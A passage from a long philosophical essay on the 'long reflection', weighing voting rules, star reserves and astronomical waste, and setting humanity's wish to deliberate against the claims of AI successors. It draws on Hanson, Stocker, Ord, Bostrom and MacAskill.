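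Hanson also worries about who would run the reflection. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, discusses what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, in which humanity may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to promote a long reflection could itself fix everyone's values permanently, and that MacAskill overlooks this risk in his own remedy. Hanson also doubts that deliberation has changed values much in the past. MacAskill partly agrees, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that good moral argument influences what people believe but is "a weak force". If so, society would have to hold back stronger forces, such as economic and military competition, for a long time before argument could prevail, and that would require the kind of central power Hanson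 fears.

### Why some would break it and others would never stop

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argues instead that somebody would break the reflection before it finished. The first group to explore the galaxy might gain so much that waiting would be against its interests. Each group would also fear that another would go first, as the Allies feared that the Axis powers would build nuclear weapons. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew they could gain by breaking the reflection, they would also know that it could never be completed.

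That conclusion is hasty, since groups can watch and deter one another. But even a small temptation is hard to contain for so long. Suppose that 20 groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of breaking out. The chance that none does so in 10,000 years is 0.999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 14 per cent. If each group's chance is instead 1 in 100 per century, the chance that the reflection lasts that long falls to about 1 in 500 million.

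Stocker infers that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. The two critics' predictions are therefore compatible, since a weak regime would soon break, while one strong enough to last 10,000 years might last forever. Stocker considers extending human life so that most participants would live to see the end of the reflection, instead of asking 500 generations to make sacrifices for distant descendants, but whether to extend life that far is one of the questions the reflection would have to decide.

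When the reflection is a claim against successors, the successors already control the stars, so they have to restrain themselves. Humans do not need a police state to keep one another from the stars. If the successors are divided into 20 factions, the same arithmetic applies to them.

Stocker also doubts that such protected conditions would produce good philosophy. Thucydides wanted his history to last for all time, but he could write it only because he lived through a particular war. Philosophers tend to defend the society that supports them, as Aristotle defended slavery. Stocker imagines a civilisation that reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, and asks whether its philosophers would admit that those minds had mattered, a question that successors would also have good reason to ask.

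Larks thinks stasis could make people worse at thinking in general. People who misunderstand the world tend to do badly in war, trade and engineering, and a reflection would weaken all these pressures to understand it. Without economic growth, one person could gain only at another's expense, so people would put more effort into arguing that they morally deserved a larger share. Larks admits that the long reflection may not rule out growth, but would prefer to reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles space. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) takes a similar approach, relying on democratically governed markets. For the claim against successors, these worries are a reason to let humans keep building and trading while they reflect, which they can do without using every star.

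Stocker ends by asking why humanity, if it could take part in a philosophical project for 10,000 years, would ever want to stop. He suspects there is no final answer to reach. Athens offered broad political participation and Sparta offered a life of shared discipline, and no city could have fully combined the two. People might go on comparing such ways of life forever.

An endless discussion need not harm anyone. A university can debate the good life for a thousand years without troubling the town around it. But if the town is not allowed to build on the surrounding fields until the debate ends, its residents have a reason to ask when it will end.

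### How much a veto can delay

A simple model shows how much the fifth step of Hanson's argument depends on the voting rule. Suppose humanity consists of several blocs that vote once a century on whether to end the reflection. In each vote, each bloc has a 90 per cent chance of voting to end it, regardless of how the others vote or how it voted before.

With 20 blocs, the chance of unanimity in any century is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent, so the reflection lasts 1/0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 8 centuries on average. With 50 blocs, the chance is about half a per cent and the reflection lasts 194 centuries on average. In both cases, nine out of ten blocs typically want to stop.

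A two-thirds rule requires 14 of 20 blocs, or 34 of 50. A proposal to end the reflection that has 90 per cent support is almost certain to pass at the first vote with either number of blocs. The table gives the average wait in centuries for this and less popular proposals.

| Chance that each bloc agrees | Unanimity, 20 blocs | Unanimity, 50 blocs | Two-thirds, 20 blocs | Two-thirds, 50 blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
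| 90% | 8 | 194 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | About 1,250 | About 56 million | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 50% | About 1 million | About 1 million billion | 17 | 130 |

The two-thirds rule stops a small minority from prolonging the reflection, but it can allow a very long one if opinion is evenly divided. It can also end the reflection too soon. At 90 per cent support, the blocs would stop after one century even if they were all mistaken, which is the overconfident early ending that Wei Dai fears. If only 14 blocs want to stop, the other six may lose futures they were still considering.

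Assuming that the blocs vote independently exaggerates the delay if they all respond to the same arguments. If they always voted together, unanimity would take only about 1.1 centuries on average.

The eight-century average understates the delay if blocs rarely change their minds, because it assumes that each bloc decides afresh every century. If each of 20 blocs instead chooses its position once and keeps it, with a 10 per cent chance of permanent refusal, the reflection has a 12 per cent chance of ending at the first vote and an 88 per cent chance of never ending.

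Independence also leaves out Hanson's fourth step, in which people grow attached to stasis. Suppose each bloc's chance of agreeing starts at 90 per cent and falls by one percentage point a century. With 20 blocs, there is then about a 55 per cent chance that they never reach unanimity. Under a two-thirds rule, a motion to end the reflection would still almost certainly pass if the blocs voted at the start. But if they first voted after 4,000 years, each would have only a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, and the motion would have a 6 per cent chance of passing. If Hanson is right about this attachment, it is risky to hold the first vote only after a long reflection.

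### Ord's reply

Ord answered Hanson in 2026, in the comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He called the plan Hanson attacks a "straw man", because only radical steps, such as superintelligence or the settlement of the galaxy, would have to wait. *The Precipice* had already said that humanity can act before it finishes reflecting, as long as it is confident about the broad shape of its goal before each bold and potentially irreversible step. Ord also guesses in the book that a bare minimum of binding international rules would provide security better than a world government would.

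This answers much of the argument well. A government that only had to prevent a few radical steps could ignore how many people bought cars. Humanity would also decide several questions separately, so a bloc that opposed settling the galaxy could not also hold up a new medicine.

But the reply does not refute the first step of Hanson's argument. If ordinary changes continue, some of them will add up to irreversible ones while people are still reflecting. Preventing this would take a broad rule, which would need the intrusive government Hanson describes. Ord can accept a narrow rule, since he wants messy social change to continue anyway, but it would protect humanity only from the largest irreversible changes, and somebody would have to decide which those are.

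Ord's two examples differ in how easy they are to police. It is clear whether a spacecraft has left for another star, but superintelligence might arrive through many improvements, none of which looked radical. Human minds can also change gradually. If people improved their brains so that they thought 2 per cent faster each year, they would think a thousand times faster after about 350 years, and no single year would be an obvious time to object.

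Ord has not settled where to draw this line. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises an interview in which Ord discusses options for a moratorium on superintelligence, including a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much capability may grow each year, and limits on the computing power used for AI research. An annual limit would only slow gradual change, whereas a ceiling could stop it. But somebody would have to measure how capable each system was, and inspectors with access to every advanced computer would have some of the power that worries Hanson.

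Ord says that Silicon Valley, or even the West, should not choose superintelligence before most of the world has seriously considered it. He thinks the choice would be extraordinarily hard to justify if fewer than half of all people wanted it. Majority support is much easier to get than unanimity, so a small group could not block superintelligence forever. But a majority would also have to agree on which steps count as radical, and that category can easily grow. *What We Owe the Future* suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Larks points out that the United States might then have to halt immigration immediately. A rule meant to keep the reflection fair could therefore forbid people from moving to another country, which few would call a radical step for humanity.

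Ord's narrow version works better as a claim against successors. They would have to leave certain stars intact, which is fairly easy to check, and nobody would have to stop human society from changing. Most of Hanson's first four steps would no longer apply. The veto would remain, because a few human blocs could still refuse, century after century, to release the stars.

### Ways to end a reflection

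The simplest solution is a fixed term of, say, 10,000 years. For most of that time the deadline would put little pressure on anyone, but people born in year 9,950 of the term would feel it as strongly as people today would if they had fifty years to settle the future of the galaxy. Anyone who liked what was due to happen at the end could refuse to compromise and wait. Wiblin's summary mentions another danger, that many actors might gather just below a moratorium's limit, ready to race when it lifts. With a fixed term, everyone would know the last day in advance and could prepare for it. Letting people extend the term would relieve the pressure, but if extensions were easy to get, the reflection could again go on forever.

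The blocs could instead lower the voting threshold over time. Suppose each of 20 blocs has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to stop at each vote. If stopping requires unanimity, the average wait is a million centuries. If the first vote requires all 20 blocs and each later one requires one fewer, down to a bare majority of 11, the average wait falls to about ten centuries. This sets no date by which everyone must finish thinking, but a small minority does face a deadline, because it knows its veto will run out. Blocs that want to stop may give up trying to persuade the others, since they can just wait. The threshold should not fall below a majority, because two groups could then pass incompatible decisions. A majority that had come to love stasis could therefore still prolong the reflection forever.

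A review body that included successors would give a say to those harmed by delay. Every century it could apply the economic stopping rule by asking whether an answer was still likely enough to justify further waiting. The body would set no end date in advance, but people whose work needed a thousand years of preparation would have reason to fear each review. Humans could continue the reflection forever if both they and the successors had to agree to end it, but if both had to agree to continue it, successors could end it at the first review and would in effect set the deadline.

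The reviewers would also need evidence about whether the reflection was finished. If they took it to be finished once people stopped changing their minds, they would end it whether people had found a good answer, grown used to a static society, or been manipulated by successors.

The remaining option is a default that gradually releases resources to successors unless the parties agree to keep them in reserve. Ord favours the opposite default for superintelligence. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides to lift it. Wiblin adds in his summary that a long moratorium might come to seem normal and so become easier to maintain. This habituation is an advantage for a moratorium on superintelligence, but it is also what Hanson fears. Ord's preference makes sense for superintelligence because creating it once could be fatal.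 Humans can release stars a few at a time, however, so that each mistake affects only a small part of the reserve.

Suppose that humans have a guaranteed minimum and a further reserve of a million stars. Unless the parties agree otherwise, 1 per cent of the remaining reserve passes to successors each century. About 366,000 reserved stars are left after 10,000 years, and about 43 after 100,000 years. If human blocs cannot agree, successors no longer have to wait for everything, and humans share the losses from their own delay. This restores some time pressure, particularly early on, when 10,000 stars pass to successors in the first century. But a conclusion reached after 10,000 years could still affect hundreds of thousands of stars, so the pressure is much weaker than under a single deadline. The best rate of release depends partly on how much successors lose each year by waiting.

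This default also moves the veto to those who want the stars released. If all 20 human blocs had to agree to suspend the release, and each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, they would fail 88 per cent of the time. Successors could block a suspension by winning over a single bloc. A suspension that needed only a two-thirds vote would be harder to block. If it lasted a single century, its supporters would have to win a new vote every century to keep the stars unreleased. Humans could go on reflecting within their guaranteed minimum for as long as they liked without delaying anyone else.

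## Astronomical waste and what successors lose by waiting

How fast humans should release reserved stars depends partly on what successors lose in each year of waiting. The best-known estimate, in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), is older than the idea of a long reflection. Stars are already burning with nobody using their light, and Bostrom estimates how many people that energy could have supported.

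### Lives forgone every second

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, which he takes to have about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. With advanced technology, the energy of one star might power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>, and simulating a convincing environment for it adds little. One star could run 10<sup>25</sup> human minds at once, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> fewer for each second.

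Some readers will doubt that a computer could have a mind, so Bostrom also makes an estimate for biological humans, assuming that 10 billion could live around an average star. The loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. The exact figure matters little to his argument, since even the most cautious estimate is enormous.

The argument assumes that the forgone lives would have been worth living, and that one person's happiness counts no less because many others are happy too. It does not require utilitarianism, because someone who values friendship, knowledge or beauty, and thinks more of them is better, will also see a huge loss.

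### Why safety still comes first

Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasted exactly a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of it, the same as the expected loss from a one-percentage-point chance of losing everything. Since the future may well be longer than that, Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

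Many writers now use Nick Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the phrase suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

At Bostrom's rate, a 10,000-year reflection is worth the delay if it lowers existential risk by at least one part in 100,000. Preventing either extinction or a bad lock-in would count towards this reduction.

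The same arithmetic can count against waiting. Hanson fears that the reflection might never end, which would leave the stars unused forever. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the expected loss is a hundred times the loss from the 10,000-year delay.

Successors also change what the argument supports. The forum essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies Bostrom's paper as the intellectual foundation for treating AI as a special case because of the danger of extinction. That danger is a reason to be careful before anyone builds successors. But successors are also intelligent life from Earth, and once they exist and are secure, they will probably settle the galaxies whatever humans do. Waiting can then do little to make a settled future more likely, so the case for waiting has to be that it would make that future better.

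### How many galaxies slip away

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) measures the loss by the galaxies that move out of reach. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group together, but the space between such groups is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves the Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the *affectable universe*. He calculates that it contains 17.5 billion galaxies and rounds this up to 20 billion because the density of galaxies is uncertain.

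The radius of the region shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as one part in 5 billion. He puts this at about 3 galaxies a year. (Dividing the rounded 20 billion by 5 billion gives 4.)

Nesov's count of 4 billion reachable galaxies is lower than Ord's, but it would fit Ord's figures if ships could reach only about 60 per cent of the speed of light, because the reachable volume varies with the cube of the speed. The share of reachable galaxies lost each year is much the same at any speed above 2 per cent of light speed.

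| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 to 4 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million (0.00002%) | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 (0.0002%) | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) | 3 to 4 million |

A civilisation that delays expanding for 50 million years loses 1 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached, and one that delays for about a billion years loses a fifth. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it improves the result in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Ord concludes that a civilisation could wait for millions or even tens of millions of years if this noticeably improved what it went on to do.

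In the economic example of the disputed star system, waiting lost 10 of 100 units. It was worthwhile only if human use had more than a 5 per cent chance of being better. Losing a tenth of the reachable universe would take about 500 million years. For the whole reachable universe, a wait of 10,000 years would therefore lose only 0.0002 of 100 units, and a one-in-a-million chance that human use was better would be enough to justify waiting.

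Häggström's complaint about fractions applies here too, because three galaxies a year is a huge loss in absolute terms. Ord admits this but holds that the relative loss is what matters for most purposes. He is right when waiting improves the whole future, since the benefit and the loss then both grow with the size of the universe. He would be wrong if humans only wanted time to decide what to do with a thousand stars of their own. That benefit stays the same however large the universe is, and successors could fairly ask humans to deliberate without delaying anyone else.

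### Comparing a delay with a reserve

A permanent reserve, like a delay, deprives successors of galaxies, so both losses can be measured in galaxies. Suppose nobody uses anything outside the solar system during a universal delay. If four galaxies out of 20 billion become unreachable each year, giving up one galaxy permanently loses as much as three months of universal delay. With Ord's unrounded figures, it is closer to four months.

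| Permanent reserve for humans | Universal delay that loses as much |
|---|---|
| The solar system | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A million star systems | Less than three minutes |
| One average galaxy | Three to four months |
| The Milky Way | About five years |
| 0.01% of everything | About 500,000 years |
| 10% of everything | About 500 million years |

The first two rows use Ord's lower estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> stars. The Milky Way counts for more than an average galaxy because it is unusually bright. By Ord's figures for starlight, the affectable universe has about a billion times the power of the Milky Way.

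Successors willing to give up 40,000 galaxies could therefore hand them to humans permanently and use the rest at once, or leave all 20 billion alone for 10,000 years and let 40,000 drift away. A reserve of 40,000 galaxies is far more than humans could use for a very long time, but under the first option successors would decide what happens everywhere else, while waiting would leave everything undecided. Judged by galaxies alone, waiting keeps futures open and loses very few of them.

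### What the count of galaxies omits

The count leaves out starlight wasted in galaxies that stay within reach. The Sun will burn steadily for roughly another 5 billion years, so each year that no one collects its light wastes about one five-billionth of what is left. For stars like the Sun, including this waste roughly doubles the loss from delay. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so each year of delay wastes a much smaller share of their light.

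Even this may overstate the loss. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. Ord expects wasted starlight to be insignificant for a civilisation that can use any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter. If so, Bostrom's 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second are a tiny part of what the same stars could support later.

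Successors might even have reasons of their own to delay using energy. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. In about 500 billion years, the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation as today. Ord presents this as an upper limit, because nobody knows whether a computer could work reliably at such low temperatures. Physicists have also questioned the whole approach. Successors who planned to wait would still want to reach distant galaxies before they receded out of reach.

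Reaching a galaxy and deciding what to do with it are separate steps, though. Ignoring the expansion of space, a ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years after a light signal that left at the same time. Humans and successors could launch the ship now, argue for several million years and still send instructions that would arrive before it. But this only works if the ship follows those instructions. Whoever controlled a fleet on its way to every galaxy would already have most of the power that humans and successors were supposed to be deciding how to share.

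The count also assumes that it doesn't matter when good things happen. Successors who valued each year 0.1 per cent less than the one before would value a galaxy they could enter in 10,000 years at about one 22,000th of one they could enter today. By their own standards, waiting that long would lose them nearly all the value, even though they could still reach almost every galaxy.

Humanity could easily lose more to danger during the wait than to receding galaxies. Ord points out that a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars is much harder to destroy than one that stays at home. Even a total risk of 1 per cent over 10,000 years would be 5,000 times the share of galaxies that recede out of reach in that time. If early settlement would remove even a thousandth of this risk, safety would be a stronger argument than waste against a universal delay.

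The figures depend on a cosmological model in which the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. The model fits the evidence well, but Ord does not regard it as settled. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, galaxies might not recede out of reach.

### Minds held back and minds never made

If successors leave a thousand star systems unused for 10,000 years, then by Bostrom's figures those stars could have supported 10<sup>30</sup> lives of a century each. Successors who already exist can complain that they wanted the stars and had to wait. Somebody might also regret that the 10<sup>30</sup> people will never live, but this is a different complaint, and those people can't make it themselves because they will never exist.

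On a total view, which counts only the sum of welfare, both losses matter, but the people who never live matter far more because there are so many of them. Which people exist makes no difference on this view, so if waiting saves energy for equally good lives later, the only loss is the energy that burns away or recedes out of reach in the meantime. The total view therefore produces the most alarming estimates of loss but also justifies waiting most readily. It would justify a delay of 10,000 years for an improvement of one part in 500,000, and existing successors would have to bear that delay for the sake of minds in the distant future.

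On a *person-affecting* view, as Bostrom formulates it, obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. A delay changes which people come to exist, but there is generally no moral reason on this view to prefer one set of future people to another, so the 10<sup>30</sup> missing lives give successors no reason to hurry. Waiting is still a loss to each successor who already exists.

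How much the existing successors lose depends on what they already have. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* predicts that digital minds will be able to think thousands of times faster than humans if they have enough hardware. A star that can run 10<sup>25</sup> minds at human speed could run about 10<sup>22</sup> at a thousand times that speed. If a trillion successors exist when the delay begins, a single star can give each of them ten billion times what a mind at the faster speed needs, so they would have little to complain about.

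Two things could revive the complaint. First, digital minds can copy themselves quickly. A population of a trillion that doubled every year would reach 10<sup>22</sup> in about 33 years, and a person-affecting view would have to count the new minds once they existed. A delay would therefore need a rule against enlarging one's claim by copying, as would a mutual right to an open future. Second, existing minds might want to grow without limit. In 2003 Bostrom doubted that the benefit of greater mental powers must fall off sharply at some point, and successors who resented a limit on their growth would be making Nesov's argument on their own behalf.

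### When successors gain more from each star

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a *super-beneficiary*. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think somebody might build such a being.

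They describe several ways to do so, covering the main theories of welfare. If welfare is pleasure, engineers could remove the boredom that makes repeated pleasures fade in humans, and might also create far more intense pleasures. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of reproducing, while no single meal improves it by nearly as much. If welfare is getting what one wants, engineers could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare includes achievement, virtue and friendship, digital minds could surpass humans in these too.

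The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively. The distinction matters for successors who have to wait. Easy copying increases the welfare a star can support mostly by adding minds that would not otherwise exist, so a person-affecting view gives that increase little weight in advance. Faster thought and stronger pleasures benefit existing minds, as Shulman and Bostrom note about speed. Someone who defends humanity's reserve by ignoring merely possible people still has to justify it to a single existing successor who would get a million times more from a star than any human could.

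Using resources efficiently doesn't always strengthen successors' claim to them. A mind that needs fourteen stars to exist loses nothing when humans keep a thousand others. In general, the more successors can do with each star, the fewer stars it takes to give every existing successor an excellent life. Their ability to benefit from resources supports a strong claim to the first few stars, but it supports a claim to all of them only if the benefits never level off or if creating more minds is itself a reason to use more stars.

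### What delay costs living humans

Humans also lose by waiting if they postpone superintelligence itself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure disease and reverse ageing.

He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody. Launching at once then gives people (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 if *p* is below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

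These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. In the first year, waiting lowers it by five percentage points, while about 2.5 per cent of people die before they can benefit, so waiting is worthwhile. Each further year reduces the risk by less, but people go on dying at the same rate. In this case, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the recommended wait is eight months.

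Delays of more than a few years are best mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. Caring less about the distant future can make the best delay much longer. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a starting risk of 80 per cent and safety progress of 0.1 per cent a year, it is 612 years. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause, probably briefly, before full deployment. He warns that a pause could do harm in many ways, for example by becoming a permanent ban.

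On these assumptions, Ord's plan to reflect for thousands of years before building superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone now alive, because they would all die before it ended. But the paper counts only people alive today. It leaves out later generations of humans, and it also leaves out successors, since it deliberately sets aside digital minds with moral status. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds the single-minded focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and says that a full judgement would have to consider more.

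Because of this restriction, the 2026 model favours launching with 19 percentage points of risk remaining, whereas the total view in the 2003 paper would justify waiting 10 million years to remove one point. The restriction would also have given any earlier generation the same reason to gamble humanity's survival on a chance of very long life, and if several generations in a row had done so, there would probably be nobody left. The deaths of living people may still be important, but they can't be the only consideration.

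When successors already exist, most of this loss disappears. They can cure cancer without dismantling stars, so humans can accept their medicine while asking them to wait before settling the galaxies. Living humans would mainly lose the chance to see how things turn out. If they had an average of 1,400 years to live and a constant risk of death, about half would survive a reflection of 1,000 years, but fewer than one in a thousand would survive one of 10,000 years. People who care about their own future therefore have a reason to prefer a shorter reflection, even if successors look after them very well.

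### Four arrangements compared

Suppose humans want 10,000 years to reflect. Under a universal moratorium, everyone stays in the solar system for that time. A static reserve gives humans only the Milky Way, which is still far more space than the Earth-Cosmos Binary requires. An expandable reserve guarantees humans the Milky Way and lets them claim other galaxies later. Successors can use those galaxies in the meantime but must leave if asked. Under a fourth arrangement, successors use nine tenths of all galaxies immediately and leave the rest untouched until humans have decided whether they want it.

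| Arrangement | Cost to successors | Futures left open to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Universal moratorium | 30,000 to 40,000 galaxies; all existing successors confined to one star system for 10,000 years | Nearly all, provided the moratorium ends |
| Static reserve | One galaxy for good, equal to about five years of universal delay | Whatever one large galaxy can support, with no say over the rest |
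| Expandable reserve | The same galaxy; later, the homes and projects in any galaxy they have to leave | Larger futures too, if successors really do leave |
| Share held back | A tenth of all galaxies unused for 10,000 years; very little for good if humans release them, a tenth of everything if humans claim them | Anything that a tenth of the galaxies can support; the other nine tenths are settled |

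Successors could reduce the loss from the held-back share by choosing it well. About a fifth of today's reachable galaxies would still be within reach even after ten billion years of delay, so if successors set aside the nearest tenth, none of it would recede out of reach during the reflection or for a very long time afterwards. A tenth spread evenly through the affectable universe would lose 3,000 to 4,000 galaxies in 10,000 years. However, successors would want the nearest galaxies first, and would at least need permission to pass through them and refuel.

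Of the four options, the static reserve involves the smallest loss and leaves humans the least. The moratorium loses only a small share of all galaxies, but it burdens the successors who already exist and have to wait, and they have the best claim to complain. Holding back a tenth of the universe avoids most of that burden, because the other nine tenths is more than enough for any population that exists at the start. On a total view, the main loss from holding back a share comes after the waiting is over. If humans claimed the whole tenth and used it badly, the loss would be as large as that from 500 million years of universal delay, so successors have much more reason to worry about how humans will decide than about how long they take. A smaller share would limit that loss, and even a thousandth would be about 20 million galaxies.

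## Deep reflection and whether AI help can make it short

Successors would have much less to complain about if humanity's reflection took ten years instead of ten thousand. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for something like this shorter reflection in *For A Deep Reflection*, a July 2026 essay. He doubts that anyone could halt progress for 1,000 years to reflect, but he thinks that with AI help people could work through the same questions in a few years, before anybody settles the universe.

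Adelstein wants people to reflect first because leading moral theories can recommend opposite futures. Suppose a trillion people were created with barely happy lives, each with a welfare of 0.5. On the total view, they would add half a trillion units of value. A *critical-level view* counts only how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, the same people would subtract half a trillion units. A civilisation that filled its galaxies with such people before settling which view is right might have done something very good or very bad.

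### How much faster AI could make it

Adelstein takes the idea of rapid progress from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. In their conservative scenario, total research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for diminishing returns, since researchers make the easy discoveries first and get in one another's way when many work at once. Even so, they estimate more than 300 years of progress in those ten years, roughly thirty times the usual speed.

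Adelstein suggests that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000, which applies an argument about technology to moral questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in subjects that researchers can advance by reasoning alone, such as mathematics, and moral philosophy looks like one of these. But unlike mathematicians, who can check a proof, philosophers have no accepted way to check a moral theory, so a million AI philosophers could produce many arguments without anyone knowing how much closer they had come to an answer.

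If it worked, a short reflection would spare successors most of what they would lose to a long one. At Ord's rate, a five-year delay loses 15 to 20 galaxies out of 20 billion. Successors who thought a thousand times faster than humans would experience those five years as 5,000, but they could run more slowly until the wait was over. A short reflection would also be easier to protect. If 20 groups each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of breaking out, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 0.2 per cent over ten years, compared with 86 per cent over 10,000 years. Most of the people who began the reflection would also live to see how it ended.

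### Viatopia and its conditions

A few years might not be enough to reach a final answer, but MacAskill's viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, does not require one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but most of earlier generations' utopias now look dreadful. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He sees much to like in this, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together and people must decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

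The long reflection is one form that viatopia could take. MacAskill gives two provisional lists of what a viatopia might need. The first contains things that would help a society whatever it was aiming for:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

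The second contains conditions that help a society steer:

- a wide variety of futures that remain possible
- people who are able and willing to reflect on their values
- public deliberation in which better arguments win over time
- decision procedures that help people realise what they value
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

Humans who accepted the offer of a comfortable solar system could have everything on the first list, but they would fail the first condition on the second list, because being confined to one solar system rules out most futures. Stability is good only if the other steering conditions hold, so the extreme stability of a permanent boundary around the solar system would be a flaw.

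The second list also counts against a reflection in which AI systems give people the answer. People might receive a correct answer within a week and be no better at reflecting, so they would have to ask again whenever a new question came up. MacAskill sets no length for viatopia. A society might reach it in a few years with a lot of AI help, and then spend centuries deciding where to go.

### Finding an answer, understanding it and living by it

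The search for an answer is the part of reflection that AI could speed up most. AI could work out the consequences of rival theories, look for contradictions and collect objections that no human had thought of. How much this would help depends on whether moral questions have answers independent of what people come to think, which is still disputed.

Understanding the answer is slower, because people have to do it themselves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold acceleration would be like this for people whose minds had not sped up. A patient AI tutor could help a great deal, but each person would still have to follow the argument, raise her own doubts and hear the replies.

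People could skip this step and trust the answer, as most patients trust a diagnosis. A patient can usually tell later whether the treatment worked, but humans who gave up a galaxy because an AI told them it was right might never find out whether the advice was good.

Coming to live by an answer takes the longest. Campaigners had published the main arguments against slavery well before Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, but Britain did not begin to free the enslaved people in most of its colonies until 1834. Faster philosophers would have done little to shorten those 27 years, because Parliament had to overcome planters who profited from slavery, and people had to get used to the idea of an empire without it.

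Suppose that humans working alone would need 1,000 years for all of this. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | Humans alone | Speed-up from AI | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer | 700 years | 1,000 times | About 8 months |
| Understanding it | 200 years | 10 times | 20 years |
| Coming to live by it | 100 years | None | 100 years |
| Total | 1,000 years | About 8 times | About 121 years |

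Even if AI made the first two stages instantaneous, the reflection would still take a century. It would take longer if living by the answer revealed a fault, because people would then have to go back and look for a better answer.

Adelstein could reply that people only need to find and understand the answer before settlement begins, and can learn to live by it afterwards. This is reasonable for decisions they can reverse, but an irreversible decision would commit whole galaxies to a way of life nobody had tried.

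### Dai's case that time is not the main problem

Wei Dai thinks humans need repair, not just time to think, which counts against a short reflection as well as a long one. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he rejects the hope that well-behaved AIs could fix things by helping people think or doing the thinking for them. He lists eight flaws, chosen because they look hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence.

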